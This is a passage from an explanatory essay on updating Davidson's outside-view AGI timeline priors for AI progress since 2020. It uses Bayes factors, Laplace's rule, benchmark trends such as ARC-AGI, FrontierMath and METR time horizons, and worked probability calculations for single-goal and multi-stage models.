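# Updating outside-view AGI forecasts on deep learning progress

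## What an outside-view AGI prior is, and how AI has progressed since 2020

An outside-view AGI prior is an estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by some date, based on the record of comparable projects and the effort already spent. Forecasters make this estimate without considering how current AI systems work or how good they are. They published several such estimates between 2020 and 2022. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so anyone using one of those estimates now has to decide how much to adjust it for that progress.

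Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. A program that did a lawyer's work for ten times a lawyer's fee would not count. The wording follows *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Others define AGI differently. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites alongside the company's recent results. "Most" is a weaker requirement than "virtually any", and the Charter's definition has no condition on price. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any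 skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Software might do most paid work and still need a thousand times more practice than a person to learn a new skill. So two forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" may be forecasting different events.

The outside view and the inside view are two ways of forecasting. Davidson takes the term "outside view" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Suppose a town council wants to know when its new tram line will open. It can add up the stages in the engineers' schedule, which is the inside view, or ignore the schedule and look up how long other towns took to build their tram lines, which is the outside view.

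With AGI, the inside view usually means estimating what the technology needs and when developers will have it. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, starts from the computation that nature needed to produce general intelligence and projects when a developer could afford to train a comparable system. Davidson's model takes the outside view. Another outside-view model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past changes in the mode of production to estimate when the next one is due. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed these models and found that the inside-view ones gave earlier dates, with a median of 2052 for Cotra's and beyond 2100 for Davidson's.

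### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probabilities in AGI forecasting are degrees of belief, since nobody can rerun the century and count how often AGI arrives. A forecaster's prior is the probability they hold before taking a body of evidence into account, and their posterior is the probability they hold afterwards. The posterior from one round of evidence serves as the prior for the next.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

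posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours are on holiday, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then she sees that their car is missing. There is a 90% chance of the car being gone if they are on holiday, and a 30% chance if they are not, because they drive to work. The Bayes factor is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and her probability rises to about 43%.

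That evening the neighbours' windows are dark. Suppose that dark windows, taken alone, are five times as likely if the family is on holiday. Multiplying her odds by five would give 15 to 4, or 79%, which is too high because much of this evidence overlaps with the missing car. If the family is not on holiday and the car is gone, they are probably out to dinner, and the windows would be dark anyway. She needs the factor for dark windows *given* the missing car, which might be only 1.5. That gives 9 to 8, or about 53%.

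The size of the factor also depends little on how striking the evidence is. A hot-air balloon over the neighbours' roof would astonish her, but it is equally likely whether the family is away or at home, so its factor is 1 and her odds don't change. If she spends the day in a room without windows, she sees no evidence and has no factor to multiply her odds by.

### The person isolated since 1956

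Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, which people usually treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns only how much went into AI research (measured in, say, researcher-years or computing power) and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign in 2021 to AGI being built by some later year.

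The answer starts from an old puzzle of Laplace's. An observer who knows nothing about the universe has watched the sun rise on each of *N* days and wants the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, spread his belief evenly over all values of that chance from 0 to 1, and updated on the *N* sunrises. The result is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), so three sunrises justify 80% and not certainty. For AGI the observations run the other way. Each year of research is a trial that might have produced AGI, and every trial so far has failed. (Davidson does not keep Laplace's even spread, which would have given AGI a one-in-two chance in the first year of research.)

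Suppose, for simplicity, that the isolated person thinks each year of research has either a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing AGI. Nobody developed AGI in the 64 years from 1956 to the start of 2020. That outcome has a probability of about 53% under the first hypothesis and about 94% under the second, so the Bayes factor is about 1.8 in favour of AGI being harder to develop. This is weaker evidence than the woman got from one missing car. It fits Davidson's conclusion that the failure to develop AGI so far is only weak evidence against AGI by 2036. One more year of failure multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.

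In 2020, OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent prose and could pick up a new task from a few examples. The isolated person hears only that another year has passed without AGI. They multiply the odds by 1.009 in favour of the harder problem, just as they would have if every AI project that year had failed.

Davidson also works out versions that count researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. In these versions, the growth of inputs affects the forecast. If they are growing fast, more trials will fall before any given date, so the chance of AGI by that date goes up. GPT-3's training run would count as a large amount of computing that did not produce AGI, but what GPT-3 could do would not count at all. Later models would be treated the same way, whatever their benchmark results. Until someone builds AGI, a person using this prior can learn how hard the problem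 is only from failures, which can only make it look harder.

Davidson did this deliberately, to find what one could reasonably believe *before* looking at evidence on how far the field has come or which steps remain. Davidson offers the result as a prior for others to update, and an appendix considers how further evidence might shift it. But the model contains only trials, successes and failures, so we can't use it to calculate how probable a given test score would be if AGI were near or if it were far away. Someone who left isolation in 2026 would therefore have a great deal of evidence but lack the Bayes factors needed to update the prior on it.

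### Progress since 2020

A *scaling law* is an observed pattern in how neural networks improve as they grow. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its error on unfamiliar text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and adjustable parameters. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in training computation removes about the same fraction of the error that further training could still remove. Developers can therefore fit the curve on small models and predict a large model's error before training it. However, the curve does not predict which tasks the large model will be able to do.

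A *reasoning model* is a language model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models also use more computation when answering, and can use more on harder questions. Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024.

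Researchers track progress mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the available scores to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. The scale is linear and has no maximum, but its numbers are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, a measure of task length.

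GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 122 in the edition of the index charted by Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data. Epoch AI lists o1-mini at about 137 (September 2024), o1 at about 143 (December 2024), o3 at about 147 (April 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (November 2025). A year later, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi's newsletter review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, lists that model at 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can differ by a few points between editions.

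FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. The latest figure is 97.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

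ARC-AGI is ARC Prize's series of tests, now in its third generation, designed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than remembered knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver must infer the rule of a grid puzzle from a few worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games, all solvable by humans, in which the player gets no instructions and must find out by trial and error what the goal is and how to reach it.

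An early version of o3 scored nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, at high cost, and still held the record the following August, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 passed it in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 scores since September 2026 come from one of two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Between requests, ARC Prize's Standard harness preserves only the notes a model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 79% with the Standard harness.

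| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 68% (Grok 4) | 16% (Grok 4) | no official score | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | The Decoder |
| November 2026 | 98.5% (several models) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, Standard harness) | ARC Prize; thezvi for ARC-AGI-3 |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR timed skilled people on most of them. METR runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the time the people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the time a person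 needs, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about 2 seconds. GPT-3, from 2020, has one of 9 seconds, and GPT-4 has one of about 4 minutes. These values depend somewhat on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours. By April 2026, the longest horizon on Globaia's chart of METR's data was roughly 17 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

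## Choosing the starting prior and bringing it up to date

Before adjusting an old estimate for progress since 2020, a forecaster needs to know which event the estimate concerns and what evidence went into it. The outside-view estimates available by 2022 differ in both.

Davidson put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 8%, and the chance by 2100 at 20%. With other inputs that Davidson found plausible, the figure for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%. (Davidson chose 2036 to allow a comparison with an earlier guess. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had given "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the economy and society, more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.)

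In the insights-based model, researchers will have AI once they have made enough discoveries. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary discoveries already exist. The model's designers listed past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a design for neural networks that process sequences, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. Extending the line gives the date when researchers will have the rest. That date is too early if later discoveries are harder to make, and too late if growing investment speeds them up.

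The phase-transitions model, which counts doublings of the world economy, builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. It forecasts the next change in the mode of production, which need not involve AI. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must also estimate how likely AI is to cause the change or follow soon after it, which requires inside-view reasoning.

Epoch AI collected the following figures in its review of January 2023.

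| Model | Event | Evidence already in the estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost | Track record of other technologies; growth in research inputs; no AGI by the end of 2020 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Insights-based | Researchers have all the insights that AI requires | Major discoveries since 1945; a guess at the fraction already made | 4% | 8% | 15% |
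| Phase transitions | A new and much more productive kind of economy, brought about by AI | Economic doublings between past changes; a guess at AI's role in the next one | 3% | 8% | 21% |

The three models give similar chances for 2100, even though they use quite different evidence.

That agreement means little, since the events differ. All three also leave a lot of probability on dates centuries away. Epoch AI suggests these dates correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody yet foresees.

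### Evidence that gets counted twice

The same review covers inside-view models and forecasts based on people's overall judgment. One inside-view model, Cotra's biological anchors, forecasts transformative AI. Another forecasts whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain. Developers might achieve this long after AGI or never attempt it.

The judgment-based forecasts come from several kinds of people:

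- AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Only 738 of 4,271 replied, and those who expected AI soon may have been keener to answer.
- Metaculus, a forecasting website, combined the predictions of 314 users in October 2022.
- Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, predicted when AI would pass a demanding Turing test. The human rival would be in the top 5% of people and could consult experts.
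- Cotra and Karnofsky each gave a personal forecast for transformative AI.

| Forecast | Kind | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside-view model | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside-view model | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
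| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra, personal | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky, personal | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

Many of these numbers are approximate. When a forecaster gave only a few dates, Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve through them and read the other values off the curve.

Epoch AI describes the explicit models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as roughly "posterior-forming". A Metaculus user in October 2022 could take into account GPT-3 and everything else that AI developers had published by then, so their forecast is a posterior on that evidence. Someone who starts from that forecast in 2026 should update only on what has happened since then.

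Updating a forecast on AI progress that it already reflects counts that progress twice. Davidson's 11% by 2050 is odds of about 0.12, and Samotsvety's 60% is odds of 1.5, which is about 12 times as high. If both forecasts concerned the same event and AI progress up to 2022 explained the whole difference, that progress would have a Bayes factor of about 12. Multiplying Davidson's odds by 12 would then give Samotsvety's 60%, but multiplying Samotsvety's odds by 12 would count the same progress again and give odds of 18, or 95%.

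Epoch AI's division into models and judgments makes Cotra's biological anchors model prior-forming, but the model's inputs already include the rate of algorithmic progress, the falling price of hardware and developers' growing willingness to pay for training. A forecaster who adopts the model and then raises the probability because algorithms have improved has to count only the improvement beyond what Cotra assumed. Cotra's personal forecast uses the same model with revised inputs, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

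Davidson's advice on updating can lead to a similar mistake. Davidson suggests that readers who trust expert surveys move the prior towards them, and that readers who find Cotra's report convincing move it towards her results. But the experts in a 2022 survey knew about GPT-3, so a reader who moves towards that survey and then updates on GPT-3 has counted GPT-3 twice.

Epoch AI also asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each model. On average, they gave half the weight to biological anchors and 28% to Davidson's model, but individual weights on Davidson's model ranged from 8% to 50%. The weighted average of all five models gave a 27% chance by 2050, compared with 57% for the judgment-based forecasts.

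Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities directly, treating each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions hold, but it combined the judgments by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The two methods give quite different results when forecasts are far apart. For example, a direct average of 1% and 50% is about 26%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

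Davidson's estimate is the most convenient starting point for updating on AI progress, because the insights-based model already includes a list of AI discoveries and the phase-transitions model needs a separate judgment about AI. Davidson's 8% already accounts for the failure to build AGI up to the end of 2020, so only the years from 2021 onwards count as new failures.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

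Davidson's result depends more on the first-trial probability than on any other input. This is the chance of AGI in the first year of research, as someone might have judged it in 1956. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes:

- *Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build.* Davidson listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so Davidson adjusted for that and got a conservative estimate of 1/300. An optimistic estimate was 1/50.
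- *Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020.* If the same method, applied to all of them, predicts an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade, the first-trial probability is too high. Davidson took 1/100 as a cautious upper limit.
- *Technologies that transformed work and society.* Assuming that history contains two of these, Davidson got an upper limit of 1/130.
- *Notable mathematical conjectures.* AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

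Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, even though the conjectures had the best data. None of the arguments is strong, as Davidson says repeatedly. Davidson preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance of AGI *by 2036* that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A reader who reproduced the calculation with 4% as the first-trial probability would get a chance of about 15% by 2036.

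### The update rule

After a number of failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

chance on the next trial = 1/(γ + n/α)

Here γ (gamma) is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, so a probability of 1/300 gives γ = 300. The variable *n* is the number of failed trials since the regime start-time. With yearly trials and a start in 1956, *n* was 64 at the end of 2020.

The remaining symbol, α (alpha), is the number of "virtual successes" and controls how quickly the forecaster gives up their initial view. The name comes from picturing the prior as a set of imaginary past observations. With γ = 300 and α = 1, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen one success and 299 failures, then adds real failures to the imaginary ones. If α were 10, the forecaster would start as if they had seen 10 successes in 3,000 trials, and another 64 failures would hardly matter.

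Davidson chose α by asking which updates looked reasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a run of 100 failures would be somewhat surprising, since it would happen about 37% of the time. Starting from 1/100, the yearly chance falls only to 1/110 after 100 failures with α = 10, which Davidson thought too small a change. With α = 0.1, it falls to 1/600 after just 50 failures, a change that seemed far too large. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

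With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research.

### Rolling the estimate forward to 2026

Take γ = 300, α = 1 and a 1956 start. At the end of 2020 the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failure was therefore 363/364. If 2021 failed, the chance of failure in 2022 was 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036. To get the chance that all 16 years fail, multiply these fractions together:

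363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 was the remainder, 16/379, or 4.2%.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left. The first factor in the product is then 369/370, so the chance that all ten years fail is 369/379. The chance of AGI in that time is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate will have fallen by more than a third over the period in which AI went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

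Other first-trial probabilities give the same pattern:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Before rounding, the later figure in every row is exactly ten sixteenths of the earlier one, because with one virtual success the denominator stays the same and only the number of remaining years changes.

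Almost all of the fall comes from the deadline getting closer. The six failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI within *the next 16 years* was 4.22% at the end of 2020 and is 4.16% at the end of 2026. The change is also small for a distant deadline: the chance of AGI by 2100 goes from 18% to 17%.

Davidson's headline figure of 8% behaves similarly. It combines yearly trials with trials that count researchers and computing power, and includes some weight on AGI being impossible. Davidson calculated in 2021 that ruling out AGI by the end of 2025 would lower the figure to 4.6%. The calculation was meant for readers who thought existing systems were too weak for AGI to arrive within five years. Those five years have now passed, so 4.6% is the model's estimate as of the start of 2026.

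Counting researchers instead of years gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, but the chance still falls over time. Each trial is now a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Davidson assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research grows by about 11%, so AI research has more trials each year than a typical field. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 7.9% at the end of 2020. If growth has continued at the same rate, it is 5.0% at the end of 2026.

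### How much computing power Davidson expected

In the version that counts computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run to date. GPT-3's training run, the largest as of September 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that spending on the largest run would reach $100 million (conservative), $1 billion (central) or $100 billion (aggressive).

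Together these assumptions mean that the largest run grows by a factor of about 1.6, 1.9 or 2.5 a year, which is slower than in the preceding decade. Davidson notes that spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, or by a factor of at least 3.2 a year. If spending had kept rising tenfold every two years, with prices falling as Davidson assumed, the largest run would have grown by a factor of 4.2 a year.

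To see what faster growth does to the forecast, one has to know how much computing power the prior assigns to the task. Davidson derived this from the yearly first-trial probability:

1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of typical research. In a field growing by 4.3% a year, total researcher-years increase tenfold about 5.5 times in that period.
2. Davidson treated one doubling of researcher-years as equal to about five doublings of computing power. An OpenAI analysis suggested the ratio: better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled.
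3. The prior therefore gives an even chance of AGI within about 27 tenfold increases in computing power, counted from what one dollar bought in 1956.
4. By GPT-3, developers had already gone through nearly 18 of them. Computation had become cheaper by 11 factors of ten, and spending on a run had risen from one dollar to $4.6 million.

The sum of 27 and 18 is 45. By the same cancellation as before, the chance of AGI during the next *m* tenfold increases is *m*/(45 + *m*). This gives 6.9% for Davidson's conservative spending and 12.3% for the aggressive spending, close to the 7% and 13% in Davidson's report. (Davidson's overall figure for this kind of trial was 15%, partly because it included versions that start counting failures much later than 1956.)

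| Growth of the largest run | Factor per year | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending reaches $100 million | 1.6 | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Spending reaches $1 billion | 1.9 | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Spending reaches $100 billion | 2.5 | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Spending rises tenfold every two years | 4.2 | 18.2% | 11.4% |

The last column assumes steady growth, so the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first row, 1.3 × 10²⁵ in the second and 7 × 10²⁵ in the third. If developers have trained anything with more than 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, growth has been faster than even Davidson's aggressive assumption.

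In a forecast made in 2020, faster growth clearly means a higher chance of AGI by 2036. The direction is less obvious in a forecast made in 2026, because past growth counts as a series of failures to produce AGI and only future growth can raise the estimate.

The trend in the last row of the table can't continue to 2036, because a single training run would then cost about $460 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. If spending instead rose tenfold every two years until the end of 2026, reaching $4.6 billion, and then slowed to reach $100 billion in 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.0%. Steady growth to the same $100 billion gives 7.7%, because more of the trials are still ahead.

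Faster growth than Davidson assumed therefore raises the current estimate only if developers can keep it up. Even then the effect is limited, because computing power would have to increase tenfold another 45 times for the chance of AGI to reach 50%. That would take 72 years if computing power grew 4.2-fold each year.

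## Updating the prior on progress as well as on non-arrival

Davidson's model treats AI research like a lottery with unknown odds, whether the trials are years, researchers or computing power. After 70 losing tickets, a player has learned that the odds are probably poor but is no closer to winning. The model therefore leaves out partial progress, which someone digging a tunnel could measure before reaching the other side.

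Davidson's prior is *time-invariant*, meaning that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. All a forecaster using it needs to know about the past is how many trials have failed.

Davidson accepts that researchers will reach AGI in many stages, each building on the last, but defends the model as only a convenient way to spread probability over dates. That is a fair defence of a prior, but the model works like a lottery and doesn't represent partial progress, so a forecaster who wants to update on progress has to add something to it. They can estimate the Bayes factor directly, divide the work into stages, or estimate what fraction of the work is done.

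### Judging the Bayes factor outright

Davidson's headline figure at the end of 2020 was 8%, or odds of 8 to 92, which a forecaster has to multiply by 11.5 to reach even odds. That calculation leaves out the years without AGI since then. Starting from 2.6%, the calendar-year figure for the end of 2026, the factor is about 37.

| Starting chance of AGI by 2036 | Factor to reach 20% | Factor to reach 50% | Factor to reach 80% |
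|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (headline figure, end of 2020) | 2.9 | 11.5 | 46 |
| 4.6% (headline figure, start of 2026) | 5.2 | 21 | 83 |
| 2.6% (calendar years, end of 2026) | 9.2 | 37 | 148 |

Someone who asserts a factor of 37 is claiming that this much progress by 2026 was 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. They might put the two probabilities at 74% and 2%, for example. Even if such progress were certain given AGI by 2036, its probability otherwise would have to be below 3%.

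That is hard to defend, because "otherwise" includes AGI in 2037. If AGI were going to arrive in 2040, we would also expect AI in 2026 to look impressive. The calendar-year model gives AGI a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 4.9% chance of arriving between 2037 and 2056. Suppose the progress since 2020 is equally likely in both cases, and impossible if AGI comes after 2056 or never. The evidence would then rule out more than nine-tenths of the prior probability, but it would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 only to 2.6/(2.6 + 4.9), or 35%, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 20.

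To get to 50% from this prior, a forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes AGI by 2036 from AGI in the following two decades. A high test score probably can't do that, but a measured rate of improvement might if the forecaster also knows how much improvement is still needed.

Multiplying the odds for a single date also doesn't determine the probabilities for other dates. The calendar-year model gives AGI a 17% chance by 2100. A forecaster who raised the probability for 2036 to 50% and left 2100 alone would be giving AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2036 than by 2100. To avoid this contradiction, they have to judge how likely the evidence would be if AGI arrived in each range of dates, and then update the probabilities for all the ranges together.

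Old forecasts of AI progress can help show how unexpected that progress was, but unexpected progress is evidence for early AGI only if it was more likely with AGI near than with AGI far off. Most people have no practised intuition for that comparison. If they model AGI development as a series of stages, they at least have to state where their estimate comes from.

### Davidson's model with several goals

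Someone might want to forecast whether three things will all have happened by 2036: physicists have a unified theory, a person has stood on Mars, and builders have finished a tower over a kilometre high. They would estimate the probability of each separately and multiply. Davidson suggests that AGI may also depend on several achievements. It might require automating driving, teaching and consulting, or it might require several breakthroughs, such as good memory and the ability to learn from few examples.

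In Davidson's "conjunctive" model, each of these goals has its own first-trial probability and its own run of failures. The goals are independent, so when one is reached, the forecaster learns nothing about how hard the others are.

Adding goals changes the probability of AGI most in the early years of research. With a single goal, the yearly chance of AGI is highest in the first year, which is implausible. With several goals, it starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. Davidson found it intuitive that AGI was more likely to be achieved in 1970 than in 1957.

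The number of goals hardly changes the forecast for 2036, however. Davidson kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research fixed at about 25%, the figure given by a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one goal. The chance by 2036 was then 4.2% with one goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, and again got similar results. This is because the forecaster in both versions knows that something is still missing, but not whether it is one step or ninety-nine.

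In an appendix, Davidson worked out what happens if they do know. The figures below are for goals that researchers have pursued without success since 1956, each with a first-trial probability of one half.

| Goals remaining at the end of 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

The figures for a single goal come from Laplace's rule. If people have worked on a goal for 64 years without achieving it, the rule gives about a 20% chance that they will achieve it in the next 16. The chance of achieving both of two such goals in that time is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and so on for more goals.

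The number of goals already reached does not affect this calculation. Davidson imagines that AGI needed 1,000 goals and that researchers have reached 997 of them. An observer would surely start to think that researchers are good at reaching such goals. In the model, the chance that they reach all three remaining goals by 2036 is still 0.8%, the same as if AGI had needed only three goals and they had reached none. Davidson uses the example to show how strong the independence assumption is and calls it fairly unrealistic, although it needs to hold only roughly, and for only two of the goals.

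The table also depends on the starting date. Davidson mentions that researchers might have begun work on some of the remaining goals only recently, but does not model this possibility. If they had spent five years instead of 64 on each of the last three goals, and the first-trial probability were still one half, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 38% instead of 0.8%.

### Stages that share one rate

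A forecaster can make the 997 successes count by going to the opposite extreme and assuming that all stages are equally hard. Suppose AGI takes five stages in sequence, and researchers complete them at a single unknown average rate. The forecaster can then learn about that rate from how many stages researchers have completed so far.

The forecaster also needs a prior over the rate, usually a gamma distribution, which works like Davidson's virtual successes. A gamma prior with shape 1 and rate parameter 20 years is equivalent to having already seen one stage completed in 20 imaginary years. The forecaster then adds real observations to the imaginary ones.

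Suppose researchers have completed four of the five stages in the 70 years since 1956. Together with the imaginary data, that makes five stages in 90 years. The chance that they complete no further stage in the next ten years is

(90/100)⁵ = 0.59

so the chance that they finish the fifth, and have AGI, is 41%.

If researchers have completed only two stages, they need three more. The data are now three stages in 90 years. The chance of exactly *j* more stages in the next ten years, when *k* are done, is

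C(*k* + *j*, *j*) × 0.9^(*k*+1) × 0.1^*j*

where C(*k* + *j*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things from *k* + *j*. With *k* = 2, this gives 72.9% for no further stages, 21.9% for one and 4.4% for two. That leaves 0.9% for three or more.

| Stages done after 70 years | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.05% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 41% |

In all four rows, 70 years have passed without AGI. A time-invariant prior would give them all the same forecast.

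(These figures already take non-arrival into account, because AGI would mean that all five stages were done. Multiplying them by a further factor for the 70 failures would count those years twice.)

To see how much the successes affect the forecast, suppose instead that the fifth stage has a separate rate with the same prior, and that researchers have worked on it for all 70 years. The other four stages are then irrelevant, and the fifth has a 10% chance of being completed within ten years. When all five stages share a rate, that chance is 41%.

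Moving from three of five stages done to four multiplies the odds of AGI within ten years by nearly eight. Most of this increase comes from having one fewer stage left to complete. If AGI needed six stages and researchers had finished four, the chance would be only 11%, not much above the 8% for three of five. With four of seven finished, it would be 2.6%.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many stages the forecaster believes are left, and less on the prior over the rate. Replacing 20 imaginary years with 50 lowers the 41% to 33%, and even 100 imaginary years give 25%.

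Nobody knows how many stages are left, so a forecast should average over the possibilities. If someone in 2026 puts a 10% chance on four of five stages being done, 30% on three and 60% on two, their chance of AGI within ten years is about 7%. More than half of that comes from the 10% chance that only one stage remains. Two people who both think AGI is probably far away can therefore give quite different forecasts because one of them gives that case a slightly higher probability.

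One weakness of this model is that it assumes a constant rate since 1956. It treats four completed stages the same whether researchers finished them at even intervals or finished three of them in the last decade. Another weakness is that somebody has to decide what the stages are. A person who lists them in 2026 can easily choose four things that language models have recently learned to do.

### Estimating the fraction of the way

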